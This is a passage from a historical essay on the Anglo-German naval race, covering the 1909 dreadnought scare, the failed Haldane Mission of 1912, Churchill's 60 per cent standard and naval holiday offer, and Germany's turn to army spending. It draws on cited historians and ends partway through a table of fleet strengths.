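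In March 1909 Germany had not yet finished a dreadnought, so the Admiralty could not check its estimate against one. The attachés had seen excellent yards and workshops, but not the delays caused by late design changes, failed inspections and slow deliveries from the firms that controlled the supply of German armour plate.

Heath, Dawson and an Argentine commission that had toured German yards before visiting Britain all confirmed that work on the ships had started early. None of them had evidence that the ships would also be finished early. Their agreement made the Admiralty more confident in both claims, when it should have been more confident only that work had started early.

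The Admiralty also took Germany's capacity as a sign of its intentions. After Slade learned of the early contracts, he wrote in his diary that Germany intended to lay down eight ships by the following Christmas. Dumas had offered a simpler explanation in August, that the yards were short of work. Tirpitz later gave the same reason for Schichau's early start.

British officials had some reason to distrust Tirpitz, who had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". This distrust justified some precaution, but it did not make a two-year German building time any more likely.

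Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the danger on purpose. Seligmann quotes Nicholas Lambert's view that it exploited public fears of Germany to get money. Seligmann replies that McKenna risked his career by reversing his position on naval spending, and that the Fourth Sea Lord, Sir Alfred Winsloe, gave the same forecasts of 17 and 21 in a private letter to another officer. An internal handbook of 1913 still recorded the early contracts as fact. This is strong evidence that most of the Admiralty was sincere. The evidence is weaker for Fisher, whose statements changed with his purpose, although he had accepted cuts in earlier years and fought hard against them in 1909.

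The mistake also affected the argument about whether Britain could safely let others go first. Balfour, whose government had ordered the *Dreadnought*, recalled a "happy period" when Britain could wait for a rival to lay down a ship and still finish a better one just as soon. He thought this period was over because Germany could now build as fast. But by his own figures, recent British ships had taken 27 to 29 months. The Germans needed at least seven months longer, so Britain could still have waited for Germany to begin a new ship before responding.

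### Who gained from the alarm

Two of the Admiralty's informants worked for arms firms, which stood to gain from a larger programme. H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned in May 1906 that Krupp was expanding, but Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". When Mulliner wrote again in 1908, Slade found nothing new in his information. The Admiralty trusted Dawson of Vickers more, probably because of his naval background, although his firm also stood to profit from new orders.

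These men did not invent the story. The first reports of early contracts came from the attachés and a German newspaper, and Tirpitz himself confirmed the basic facts. Mulliner became famous only after August 1909, when he complained in *The Times* about how the Admiralty had treated him.

The Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet, joined the Conservative opposition in demanding eight ships immediately. A Conservative MP supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The scare gave the party a way to attack the Liberal cuts of 1906–08, though its motion of no confidence failed. Fisher got the large programme he wanted but lost some credibility. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1909) reminded readers that he had told the public to "sleep quiet in your beds" sixteen months earlier.

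The government eventually ordered all eight ships, which Kelley L. Ross's *Dreadnought* (2004) counts as six battleships and two battlecruisers. McKenna's estimates for 1910–11 reached £40.6 million (Hansard, 1910). Lloyd George included the cost in his "People's Budget" of April 1909, which the House of Lords rejected that November. The Liberals lost their majority in the election of January 1910 but stayed in office with Irish support, and the budget passed that April. Britain had found a way to fund its fleet through taxes, which Bülow had failed to do in Germany.

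The eight ships brought Britain's orders since 1905 to 20 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, the same number that Cawdor's four a year would have produced, so the Liberals had in effect postponed four ships. In a speech at Glasgow in April 1909, reported in Papers Past's *The British Navy*, Asquith argued that building faster would have left Britain with too many outdated ships, because the newer *Neptune* type was 30 per cent better than the original *Dreadnought*. The delay therefore had some military value, but it also let Germany narrow the gap in ships ordered, which made the scare more believable.

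On McKenna's schedule, Britain would have had 16 ships in the spring of 1912 without the contingent four, while Germany had ten. Ministers could not have known this for certain in 1909, but they could have waited to see how quickly Germany finished its first dreadnoughts. The first two *Nassaus* were complete in May 1910, only a month after the date set for the contingent ships.

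## The Haldane Mission of 1912 and why it failed

The two governments kept talking after Britain ordered eight ships in 1909. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who became German Chancellor that July, thought that only an understanding with Britain could protect Germany against France and Russia, and he saw Tirpitz's fleet as the main obstacle. He spent two and a half years looking for a British promise that would justify building fewer ships. In February 1912 the British Cabinet sent Richard Haldane, the Secretary for War, to Berlin to see whether a bargain was possible. Britain would not make the promise Bethmann wanted, and Germany enlarged its navy again that summer.

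### Talks without a result, 1909–1911

Late in 1909 Bethmann began discussing a naval and a political agreement with Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador in Berlin. He was prepared to slow German building for a few years, but he would not change the total number of ships in the Navy Law. In return he wanted assurances about what Britain would do in a European war. The British would have saved some money in the early years but later faced the same German fleet.

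Tirpitz's terms were harder. He would accept only a ratio between the fleets that left Germany some chance in a war with Britain, and he also wanted a political agreement in Germany's favour. The Emperor backed Tirpitz, so Bethmann was negotiating over a fleet he did not control. In October 1910 Tirpitz convinced the Emperor that any concession would end in a "fiasco".

The two sides also discussed a smaller step, an exchange of information about their navies. This would not have limited either fleet, but it might have prevented another scare like that of 1909. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) describes how Captain Hugh Watson, British naval attaché from August 1910, promoted the idea to all the senior German officers and officials he met. On 24 August he spoke to Tirpitz from two sets of notes, one authorised by the First Lord and the other suggested by the director of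 naval intelligence. The Foreign Office later reprimanded Watson for interfering in a political matter, and the Admiralty disowned him. After the effort collapsed, he became much more suspicious of Tirpitz and of what he called "the Large Navy Party".

In the summer of 1911 a dispute over Morocco interrupted the political talks. French troops had marched to Fez, which suggested that France was claiming more than Germany had agreed to in 1906. On 1 July Germany sent the gunboat *Panther* to the Moroccan port of Agadir, and for several weeks Germany would not tell Britain why. Germans took Lloyd George's speech in the City of London on 21 July as a warning that Britain would side with France. Germany backed down, and newspapers abroad reported that England had stopped Germany.

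Tirpitz recalled that nobody had consulted him about sending the *Panther* and that he thought it a blunder. Still, it gave him the reason he needed for his next Novelle. In the autumn he told Bethmann that Germany had suffered a diplomatic defeat and should respond with a naval bill. Bethmann resented the word "defeat" and feared that a bill would lead to war with Britain.

### Ballin, Cassel and the three British points

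The next approach came through two businessmen. Albert Ballin ran the Hamburg-America shipping line and was a friend of the Emperor. Sir Ernest Cassel, a German-born financier in London, had been close to King Edward VII and also knew the Emperor well.

Accounts differ on who initiated the mission. Röhl (2014), in *Doomed to failure*, credits the initiative to Ballin and Cassel themselves. Haldane, who published his record of the mission after the war, understood that the Emperor had sent a message through Cassel in January 1912. Winston Churchill, First Lord of the Admiralty since October 1911, recalled that he and Lloyd George had proposed sending Cassel to Berlin, with the agreement of Asquith and the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey.

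This confusion affected the bargaining. Röhl writes that Wilhelm took Britain's readiness to talk as proof that his battle fleet had frightened London. If he was right, he had good reason to keep building and wait for a better offer.

Cassel arrived in Berlin on 29 January with a short memorandum that Grey, Churchill and Lloyd George had prepared. It made three points:

1. Germany should recognise that naval superiority was essential to Britain. It should not enlarge its present naval programme, and if possible should slow and reduce it. The memorandum called this point "fundamental".
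2. Britain did not want to obstruct German colonial expansion and would discuss whatever Germany hoped for.
3. Britain would welcome mutual assurances that neither country would join aggressive plans or combinations against the other.

Britain wanted the first point and offered the other two. Bethmann was more interested in the third, which he hoped to turn into a promise of neutrality. According to Röhl, Bethmann had told the Emperor on 10 January that an agreement could bring Germany the Portuguese and Dutch colonies and the Belgian Congo, and would "drive a wedge into the Triple Entente" of Britain, France and Russia. Cassel, however, reported that the Germans did not seem to know what they wanted on colonial matters.

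Cassel also brought back Bethmann's summary of the new naval bill. Churchill read it overnight and wrote to Grey on 31 January: "The spirit may be good, but the facts are grim." He suggested that Germany might carry out its programme over twelve years instead of six, in which case Britain could slow down too. On 3 February the ministers replied through Cassel that they would negotiate if naval spending was open to discussion and there was a fair prospect of settling it. Four days later the Emperor opened the Reichstag with a speech announcing bills to enlarge the army and the navy. The speech, given just before Haldane began his talks in Berlin, made it much harder for the German government to withdraw the naval bill without embarrassment.

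### What the draft Novelle added

Under the existing schedule, Germany would lay down two capital ships a year from 1912 to 1917. The draft added a third in every other year, making 15 ships instead of 12. Churchill had planned 21 British ships over the same six years and now wanted 27, two more for each extra German ship.

The larger change was in the number of fully crewed ships ready to fight. The table is based on Churchill's report to the Cabinet on 14 February, which he gave after the Admiralty had studied the full text.

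| | Existing German law | Draft Novelle |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships in the active battle fleet | 17 | 25 |
| Battlecruisers and other large cruisers | 4 | 12 |
| Small cruisers | 12 | 18 |
| Destroyers with full permanent crews | half | all or nearly all |
| Officers and men | 86,500 by 1917 | 101,500 by 1920 |

The draft also funded more submarines but did not specify the number. The Admiralty guessed fifty or sixty, because the draft provided 121 extra officers for them.

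German sailors were short-service conscripts, and a new intake joined every autumn. Through the winter the two active squadrons were full of recruits, and the fleet was in poor condition to fight. Tirpitz wanted to correct this by bringing a reserve squadron into permanent service as a third active squadron. Ships could then keep almost the same crew throughout the men's service. He presented this as a cheap improvement in quality that required only three new ships in twenty years.

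The German fleet's winter weakness had been a relief to the British, and the third squadron would remove it. Churchill reasoned that an attacker can choose a day when its whole fleet is ready, while the defender has to fight with whatever is available. Against 25 German battleships in full commission, he thought Britain needed 40 that could be ready within 24 hours. It had 22 in full commission in home waters. He estimated that responding to the German naval bill would cost an extra £3 million a year or more.

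Both men were describing the same reform. A fleet ready to defend itself in January could also attack then, and Britain could not tell from the crews and squadrons which Germany intended. Cancelling the three ships would not have solved Britain's problem, because the third squadron would mostly use battleships that Germany already had.

### 8–10 February in Berlin

Haldane travelled under the pretext of university business and had no power to conclude anything. He told his hosts he had come only to explore whether an agreement was possible. His record of the visit, based on notes he made after each conversation, is the most detailed British one. He published it after the First World War, during which critics had accused him of being too friendly to Germany, so he had reason to stress how firm he had been.

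On 8 February Haldane met Bethmann at the British Embassy and told him that Britain had no secret military treaties. This was true, although British and French officers had been discussing joint operations for years. He also warned that Germany could not count on British neutrality if it attacked France. Britain could not accept German control of the French Channel ports, and it had treaty obligations to Belgium, Portugal and Japan. Haldane added that Britain would lay down two ships for every extra one Germany built. Bethmann replied that his admirals and generals were difficult, and Haldane said that Britain's were at least as bad. Bethmann proposed a neutrality agreement, but his first version was too broad for Haldane to consider.

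On 9 February Haldane had lunch with the Emperor and Empress at the palace, then spent almost three hours discussing the navy with the Emperor and Tirpitz. The Emperor gave him a confidential copy of the draft Novelle. Haldane put it in his pocket without looking at it, because he could see it needed careful study. He later wrote that London had known only that the bill included more battleships, but Churchill's letter of 31 January already discussed the third squadron and the extra men. The full text added detail, especially about destroyers and submarines.

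Tirpitz wanted Britain to make some commitment about its own shipbuilding and called the two-power standard hard on Germany. Haldane answered that both countries must remain free to build what they needed. He said an agreement would be "bones without flesh" if Germany began it by laying down more ships. They then discussed getting around the problem by leaving shipbuilding out of the agreement. Once it was concluded, the Emperor would announce that he no longer wanted the new law in its original form, and Germany would delay it and spread the ships over a longer period.

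Tirpitz was willing to start the first of the three extra ships in 1913 instead of 1912. In his memoirs he claimed that Haldane had asked for such a gesture largely for the sake of form, to "lubricate the negotiations", and that he had therefore "sacrificed the ship". Haldane recalled insisting on a "fundamental modification" of the programme, but also telling the Emperor that he personally thought an agreement would be valuable even if Germany kept building, and that the British public would not accept one while it did. This was honest but unwise, because it suggested that the British government might settle for a small concession that it could present well at home.

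That same day Churchill said in a speech in Glasgow that the navy was a necessity for Britain, while for Germany it was "more in the nature of a luxury". In German the word suggested extravagance, and *Luxusflotte* became an angry catchphrase in the press. Many Liberals in Britain also thought the speech badly timed.

Churchill later wrote that Haldane had told the Cabinet that the speech was a great help and that he had read parts of it aloud to the Emperor and Tirpitz. This is hard to fit into the timetable, because Haldane's record has only one meeting with them, on the afternoon of the day Churchill spoke. Churchill Archive's *The Origins of The First World War* notes that Churchill published his history, *The World Crisis*, in 1923, during an intense debate about who had caused the war. The speech annoyed Germans, but Tirpitz had decided what he would offer before he could have read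 it.

On 10 February Haldane saw Bethmann for the last time. Bethmann said that the forces against him were almost too strong to overcome, and that he could not separate a slower building programme from the neutrality agreement. He produced a draft in four articles. Haldane told him there was no prospect of Britain accepting it, and the two men began to rewrite it. They also talked amicably about Africa and the Baghdad railway, which Germany was building through the Ottoman Empire.

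The mood in public was hopeful. The Dominion's *Lord Haldane at Berlin* (1912) carried a Viennese newspaper's report that both sides wanted a lasting agreement. A week later, according to a cable in Papers Past, the conservative *Kreuzzeitung* said no British statement on relations with Germany had produced such a "joyous echo" for many years.

Haldane came home privately worried. He expected Germany to insist on the naval law, had heard talk that Tirpitz might replace Bethmann as Chancellor, and had found nobody clearly in charge of German policy.

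### The neutrality formulas

Bethmann's draft of 10 February would have obliged each country to observe at least "benevolent neutrality" if the other became involved in a war. This meant staying out of the war while favouring the other country in ways open to a neutral. Article 2 barred each country from joining any combination directed against the other. Article 4 exempted existing treaties but prohibited new ones that would make neutrality impossible.

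Haldane wanted to limit the promise to unprovoked attacks and aggressive plans. A later version of the German draft, which the British Foreign Office published during the war, includes wording close to his and limits neutrality to wars in which the country concerned "cannot be said to be the aggressor". This text is probably the draft as rewritten on 10 February, or something very close to it.

Grey presented a Cabinet-approved formula on 14 March. Britain would pledge to make no unprovoked attack on Germany and pursue no aggressive policy towards it. Britain would also declare that none of its existing treaties or understandings had aggression against Germany as its purpose, and that it would not join one that did. Count Metternich, the German ambassador, thought this inadequate and proposed two alternative additions, either of which would have committed Britain to neutrality in a war "forced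 upon Germany". Grey then offered a slightly stronger version, in which Britain would "neither make nor join in any unprovoked attack".

Two hypothetical wars show the difference. In the first, Germany attacks France without provocation. In the second, Austria-Hungary and Russia quarrel in the Balkans, Germany supports its Austrian ally, and France supports its Russian one.

| Formula | Germany attacks France | A Balkan quarrel brings in Germany and France |
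|---|---|---|
| Bethmann's first draft | Britain must stay neutral, unless an existing treaty such as the Belgian one requires otherwise | Britain must stay neutral, with the same exception |
| Revised German draft | Britain may help France | Britain must stay neutral unless it can call Germany the aggressor |
| Grey's formula, first and final versions | Britain may help France | Britain may help France, but may not take part in an unprovoked attack on Germany |
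| Grey's formula with either of Metternich's additions | Britain may help France | Britain must stay neutral if the war was "forced upon" Germany |

Only Bethmann's original draft would have restricted Britain in the war that began in August 1914. Even under that draft, because the German army invaded Belgium on its way to France, Britain could have cited its treaty with Belgium and gone to war under the exception in Article 4, although Haldane feared that the draft would cause difficulties over Belgium too.

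The main problem with a written promise of neutrality was that Germany could let Austria-Hungary begin the fighting and then join in against Russia. France would have to help Russia, and Germany could say that France and Russia had forced the war upon it. A British government that disagreed would have to break its promise, or at least appear to, in the first days of a crisis. The Foreign Office made this argument in its wartime account, when it knew how the war of 1914 had begun. But Grey had already drawn the main distinction in March 1912, when he told Metternich that Britain would not support a French attack on Germany but might not be able to sit still if Germany wanted to crush France.

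The exception for existing treaties also favoured Germany, which could still have fought beside Austria-Hungary and Italy, its partners in the Triple Alliance. Britain had treaty obligations to Japan, Portugal and Belgium but none to France, and the draft would have prevented it from adding one.

Grey avoided the word "neutrality" because he thought people would read more into it than the text contained. Haldane and the Colonial Secretary, Lewis Harcourt, pressed him to use it, but he refused. Grey's biographer T. G. Otte sees the refusal as consistent with Grey's wider policy. Grey had not promised France unlimited support either, and he wanted both France and Germany to remain unsure what Britain would do.

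*Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the mission, argues that historians from Sidney Fay in 1928 to Paul Kennedy in 1980 were wrong to say that Bethmann never moved from his demand for absolute neutrality. The thesis is right about the wording, since both the revised draft and Metternich's additions would have left Britain free to oppose a German war of aggression.

According to the British record, Metternich said in March that the Chancellor, Bethmann, could recommend giving up the essential parts of the Novelle only in return for a far-reaching and unambiguous neutrality agreement. He admitted that this amounted to absolute neutrality. The record is one-sided, since the Foreign Office published it to answer a German account, but the request makes sense. A clause that excluded wars of aggression would have let Britain decide who the aggressor was, and Bethmann needed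 something more certain to persuade the Emperor to give up ships. He had accepted that condition on paper, but then asked for a guarantee that Britain would make little use of it.

### Promise first or ships first

The two governments also disagreed about what to settle first. Britain had put the naval question first in its January memorandum, while Bethmann wanted to agree on the political relationship first and leave the details until later. In Cabinet on 14 February, Harcourt and Lord Crewe wanted to keep discussing colonies regardless, but Asquith and Lloyd George would do so only if Germany reversed its naval expansion.

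Whichever side conceded first took a risk. If Germany cut its programme before Britain promised neutrality, it would lose years of construction and might get nothing in return. If Britain promised first, Germany could pass another Novelle a few years later, as it had in 1906 and 1908, and Britain would then have to choose between keeping its word and answering the new threat.

The negotiators found a reasonable solution to the problem of who would concede first. When Metternich asked for British counter-proposals in March, he said they would not bind Britain unless Germany satisfied it on the naval question. His own additions to Grey's formula were conditional in the same way. The two countries could therefore have exchanged a promise for a naval reduction at the same moment, without either having to trust the other to follow. The talks failed because the two sides could not agree on how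 much each should give.

The thesis *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War* uses the mission to test the international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau's claim that disarmament has no chance until the countries involved have reached a political settlement. It accepts the claim but adds that a political settlement itself requires each side to regard the existing naval balance as legitimate. It argues that Britain and Germany could not do this while Britain kept to the two-power standard and Germany to the risk theory.

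By 1912 the two countries' naval standards were surprisingly close, which makes it harder to blame the mission's failure on ship numbers alone. Churchill told Parliament in March that Britain would now aim for 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany, as long as Germany kept to its existing naval law. That meant 96 British ships for every 60 German ones, while the two-to-three ratio that Tirpitz's office had aimed for in 1900 would have meant 90. The larger obstacle was what Germany wanted in exchange for accepting such a ratio.

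### The end of the talks and the Novelle of 1912

*The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (Langhorne, 1971) describes the shock at the Admiralty when its experts read the draft law that Haldane had brought back. Grey sent their objections to Berlin on 24 February. The Emperor was disappointed and wanted the British to return to what he regarded as Haldane's original offer. When he heard that Britain might bring battleships home from the Mediterranean, he threatened to treat the move as a cause for war and to mobilise. Bethmann offered his resignation, and the Emperor backed down.

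Bethmann had shown he could stop the Emperor from starting a war over fleet movements, but he could not make him give up the Novelle. On 12 March Metternich said Germany might withdraw the bill in return for a suitable formula. Within days he said the bill could only be modified.

On 18 March Bethmann telegraphed to Metternich that the British formula was "worthless to our purpose". Langhorne considers the formula a real concession and the closest Britain would come to neutrality. Churchill presented his naval plans to the Commons the same day, including a first proposal for a naval holiday, before the government knew of the rejection. Bethmann soon told London that the Novelle would go ahead because Britain could not accept the larger formula. The two sides kept up the appearance of negotiating for about two more months, mainly because neither wanted to be blamed for stopping. Their discussions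 of colonies and the Baghdad railway went better and continued until 1914.

While Grey argued about wording, Churchill and the retired Lord Fisher argued about how Britain should respond to the German bill. Fisher objected to announcing a programme years ahead, and wrote on 13 February that "the great secret" was to put off each ship until "the very last hour", see what the rival had irrevocably started, and then build something 50 per cent better, which Britain's fast shipyards would finish just as soon. This was almost exactly the argument against building HMS *Dreadnought* in 1905, a ship Fisher himself had built. He seems to have believed that Britain should both surprise its rivals and wait for them, and he may have seen no conflict because British yards could usually do either.

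Churchill preferred to publish Britain's intentions. He thought the German navy had "lived and fattened" on uncertainty about whether Britain would give up. If Britain committed to a 60 per cent lead over the existing German programme, and to two ships for each extra German one, Germany would know in advance that a larger Novelle would leave it further behind. He also hoped to use the programme in negotiations by offering to reduce it if Germany reduced its own. Fisher withdrew his objection once he learned that Churchill did not intend to put the numbers into an Act of Parliament.

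The Novelle became law in June 1912. It raised the planned battle fleet from 38 battleships to 41 and created the third active squadron. As Tirpitz's concession, the law set starting dates for only two of the three new battleships. In his memoirs Tirpitz described this as a reduction from three to two. Churchill also counted it as a ship given up, and he cut his own plan from 27 ships to 25, not counting one paid for by the Malay States. The mission led to no other reductions in building, and Germany could still order the third ship whenever the Reichstag would pay for it.

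### Explanations of the failure

In 1928 Fay argued that the mission failed because Britain would not limit its freedom to help France and Germany would not make serious naval concessions. He wrote before Britain had published its diplomatic documents for the period, which came out in 1930, as Dominion's *Origins of War* reported. These documents have not overturned his view. Röhl also thinks the two countries' aims were incompatible, and emphasises Germany's hope that an agreement would split the Entente and make Germany the dominant power on the Continent, which British policy was trying to prevent.

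This explains the result best, but it makes Germany sound more united than it was. Tirpitz did not want the bargain and suspected from the beginning that the British approach was a trick to sink his naval bill. Bethmann wanted a bargain, but to overcome Tirpitz he had to bring the Emperor a very large political gain. Even the smallest British promise that would have worked in Berlin was more than Grey would give. A Chancellor with real control over the navy might have accepted less.

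Other historians put more weight on misunderstanding. E. L. Woodward, writing in 1935, thought the Germans had mistaken Haldane's tentative remarks for firm offers, although they knew his visit was unofficial. Wolfgang Mommsen partly blamed Haldane for not objecting when Tirpitz explained how little he would concede, which let Tirpitz and the Emperor think it was enough. Rainer Schmidt disagrees because Haldane had specifically asked Germany to drop the three ships or build them over twelve years.

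The evidence partly supports both views. Haldane asked for a major change, but he also helped to design an agreement that left out shipbuilding and told the Emperor that he valued an agreement for its own sake. The misunderstanding explains the Emperor's anger in March, when he thought Britain had gone back on its word. It does not explain why the talks failed, because by mid-March both sides understood each other's position and still could not agree.

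Niall Ferguson blames Britain, arguing that Bethmann reasonably wanted something in return for recognising British naval superiority and that the British were inflexible because they were already winning. Britain did have little need for a deal. If Germany had dropped all three ships, Britain could have saved six. At the original *Dreadnought*'s price, these would have cost about £10.5 million, or £1.75 million a year over six years, when the annual naval estimates were already above £40 million. Even Churchill's full figure of £3 million a year was a small saving compared with the danger of having to stand aside while Germany defeated France.

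Britain did offer colonies and a promise not to attack in return for Germany giving up ships. Whether Britain should have offered neutrality as well depends mostly on how dangerous a German victory over France would have been. Ferguson thinks Britain could have tolerated one, while Grey's Cabinet thought it would leave Germany in control of the Channel coast.

Christopher Clark doubts that the mission had much chance. The Cabinet had sent a man without authority, on a false pretext, and powerful people in both countries opposed him. Letters from Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, support the point about opposition. In one quoted by Langhorne, dated 18 February, eight days after Haldane's last meeting, Nicolson worried that a formula would offend Russia and especially France. By July, he was writing that his "whole efforts" went into preventing any understanding.

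But Nicolson was only an adviser, and in March the Cabinet approved a formula despite his fears. Tirpitz had much more influence on the outcome, and he had the Emperor's support for the bill before Haldane arrived.

Mommsen also criticised Bethmann and his foreign secretary, Kiderlen-Wächter, for failing to see that London would never offer unconditional neutrality. He thought that only small steps to build confidence could have led to an agreement. An exchange of naval information would have been such a step, since neither country would have had to give up a ship and Britain would have remained free to help France. The two governments had discussed an exchange for months before Agadir without agreeing even on that.

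## How the race ended, 1912–1914

The naval race ended without a treaty. After the Haldane Mission failed, Britain announced how many capital ships it would build for each German one. Germany ordered fewer ships than Tirpitz wanted, and in February 1913 he told the Reichstag that he could accept roughly the ratio Britain had chosen. By then the German government had begun directing additional funding to the army.

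### The 60 per cent standard

Churchill set out the new standard in the Commons on 18 March 1912. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912 13*, Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts and battlecruisers than Germany as long as Germany kept to its existing Navy Law. If Germany added ships to that law, Britain would lay down two for each extra ship.

The new standard replaced the two-power standard, which had suited a time when the most likely enemies were France and Russia together. Churchill thought a single German fleet, well trained and close to British shores, was more dangerous than two allied fleets of similar size. People had begun to count the United States to make the old standard demanding enough, and he thought it made much less sense as a result.

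Churchill acknowledged that a lead of 60 per cent would be too small for the navy as a whole. He could accept it in the newest ships because Britain still had far more pre-dreadnoughts. He told the House that if all the dreadnoughts in the world sank that night, British superiority would increase. The old fleet had evidently kept much of its value more than five years after HMS *Dreadnought* entered service. As the older ships lost value, however, the ratio in new ones would have to rise, possibly to two to one.

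The table shows what the rule meant for ships laid down over the six years from 1912. In the last row, both countries skip 1913, when Germany planned three ships and Britain five.

| German programme | German ships | British ships | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| Two ships added, as in the final Novelle | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| Three ships added | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| Two ships added, but none laid down in 1913 | 11 | 20 | 9 |

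If Germany added *x* ships to its existing programme, Britain's lead in new ships would be 9 + *x*, so Germany could reduce the lead only by building fewer ships.

In 1909 the Admiralty had tried to guess German plans from nickel purchases and the state of the shipyards, and the Germans could not have known in advance how Britain would respond. Under the new rule, a German minister could work out the British response before asking the Reichstag for a ship, and the British could find most of what they needed to know in a published German law. The rule could deter Germany only if Germans believed Britain would pay for the ships. Churchill encouraged that belief by pointing out that the taxes in the 1909 budget had paid for the larger fleet without further taxes or borrowing.

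The rule was less clear in practice than its arithmetic suggested. Churchill reserved the right to build more if the Mediterranean navies grew, and he did not count ships that the rest of the empire paid for. In March 1913 he expected the British Empire to build nine capital ships that year, apparently the five in his own programme, one from the Malay States and three that Canada was considering. Canada's parliament then blocked its three ships. Notes in Langhorne show that in June the *Daily News* could not tell from Churchill's statement whether he meant to build three more in their place. The German Chancellor and foreign secretary protested.

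### The naval holiday

In the same speech of March 1912, Churchill proposed a naval holiday, a year in which neither country would lay down a capital ship, and suggested 1913. He said Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million. By giving up three ships, it would also keep Britain from building five, more than he expected it could hope to eliminate in a brilliant naval action. The plan needed no negotiation or treaty because Britain normally began its ships after Germany had started, so if Germany laid down none, Britain could do the same.

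Germany did not accept the offer, and on 26 March 1913 Churchill repeated it for 1914, or for 1915 if 1914 was too soon. In Hansard's *Mr Churchill's Statement*, he compared the naval powers to half a dozen manufacturers who replaced their machinery every year without increasing their output or profits. A faster ship gave no advantage once every navy had one, and countries were making their own fleets obsolete along with their rivals'. Admiral Richards had made much the same complaint about the *Dreadnought*.

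Churchill nevertheless went on to praise the switch to 13.5-inch guns, which would give Britain sixteen ships with these guns before any other navy had one afloat. He also described a new type of fast battleship with heavier guns and better protection than any yet designed. He saw no contradiction, because the holiday was meant to let everyone stop at once, and a country that stopped improving its ships while others continued would soon be "hopelessly outclassed".

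The German government had several reasons to refuse. Its official position, in a document that Langhorne quotes, was still that British countermeasures made no difference to its programme. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, thought Churchill's 1913 speech was friendly but regretted it, because Tirpitz had just managed to present his estimates quietly and the newspapers would now start quarrelling again. According to Hansard (1913), an MP told Churchill in August that the semi-official German publication *Nauticus* had also raised difficulties with the plan.

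Henderson, the new British naval attaché in Berlin, gave the fullest explanation in November 1913. He thought the German government might have liked to save the money, which could have helped pay for a new insurance scheme. But the navy's supporters were too strong, and they had convinced the public that Germany needed a fleet of a fixed size by a date set in law. Going back on this was "practically a constitutional impossibility". Henderson warned that repeating the offer would only help those who wanted a larger fleet.

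Churchill had said that the holiday would leave the relative strength of the navies unchanged. This appealed to Britain, which was ahead, but Tirpitz's whole policy was meant to change that balance. Churchill also admitted in 1913 that other navies would keep building unless France, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Italy joined in. The offer was still fair in numbers, since Britain would have given up more ships than Germany. It failed largely because the Navy Law worked as Tirpitz had intended.

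### Germany turns to the army

Tirpitz had counted on the Novelle of 1912 to keep Germany building three large ships a year, but it added only two ships with fixed starting dates. Germany therefore planned 14 over six years, an average of 2.3 a year. Its building rate fell from four a year just as Britain was committing itself to about four.

At the German Navy League's meeting on 9 June 1912, members were already calling for five more armoured cruisers and about 5,000 more men by 1917, according to a British attaché's report printed in *Britannia Victorious* (Seligmann, 2024). But there was no further Novelle before the war.

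The race ended mainly because of the German army's expansion. In 1912 the Reichstag passed an army bill alongside the naval one, and in 1913 it passed a much larger army bill, which added well over 100,000 men to the peacetime force. The government paid for much of the expansion with a special levy on wealth, intended to raise about a billion marks, roughly twice the navy's budget for the year.

Several changes on land made this urgent. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan and building railways that would bring its army to the German frontier sooner. Serbia and its allies defeated the Ottoman Empire in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and a stronger Serbia would leave Austria-Hungary with fewer troops to spare against Russia. German generals planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, and a battle fleet was of little use for that.

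Germany could have afforded larger forces, but its central government still found it difficult to raise taxes. Large ships were becoming more expensive to build and to keep in service. Churchill had predicted in 1912 that the cost of crews and maintenance would eventually slow German construction, as it had strained British budgets for years.

Captain Watson, the British attaché in Berlin, had another explanation. In his reports after the 1912 Novelle, which Seligmann summarises, he wrote that Tirpitz and the "Large Navy Party" were losing influence because Britain had shown that it would keep its lead. He may well have been partly right, since a fleet that could never catch up was harder to justify to taxpayers. But Germany would have needed a bigger army even if Britain had never announced its standard, so Watson probably gave British firmness too much credit.

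### Sixteen to ten

Tirpitz spoke to the Reichstag's budget committee on 6 February 1913, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1913). He said that Churchill's ratio of 1.6 British dreadnoughts to each German one was acceptable for battleships. According to a translation read in the Commons and printed in Hansard, his reasons were that the ratio made Germany difficult to attack, that the Navy Law would maintain it, and that Germany needed no more.

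Tirpitz conceded less than he seemed to, because the ratio was close to his original target of two-thirds of British strength. He could therefore present the British standard as a success for his own plan.

Tirpitz and Churchill also counted different ships. Churchill meant dreadnoughts and expected the ratio to rise as Britain's older ships wore out. Tirpitz counted in squadrons of eight battleships, and said Britain had eight squadrons to Germany's five. According to The New York Times' *British Navy Ratio Not Quite Germany's* (1913), this covered the whole battle fleet, including older ships. British critics quoted in the article warned that Tirpitz would be disappointed if he hoped to make the ratio permanent. Over the next few years Britain planned to lay down 25 ships to Germany's 14, or nearly eighteen to ten.

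Churchill told the Commons in March that one could argue, from Tirpitz's words, that Germany should begin no more ships until Britain did. He chose not to press this argument with Berlin because he thought it would bring only a refusal and a quarrel. A treaty would have forced the two governments to agree on which ships counted and for how long, and they probably couldn't have done it. Without one, each could accept the "sixteen to ten" ratio while interpreting it in its own way.

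Relations improved, and people on each side credited their own navy. Churchill attributed the calmer mood partly to confidence in British strength. According to Langhorne, Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office took Tirpitz to be claiming in February 1914 that the German Navy Law had made Britain friendlier out of fear. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that either navy deterred the other side.

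### The fleets and their cost

The following table counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers from the day each navy commissioned them. German ships usually then began several months of trials, so the first two *Nassaus* appear in 1909 although they were not complete until May 1910. The British total includes the *Australia* and the *New Zealand*, which those two countries paid for.

| Date | Britain | Germany | British lead |
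|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| End of 1907 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| End of 1908 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| End of 1909 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| End of 1910 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| End of 1911 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
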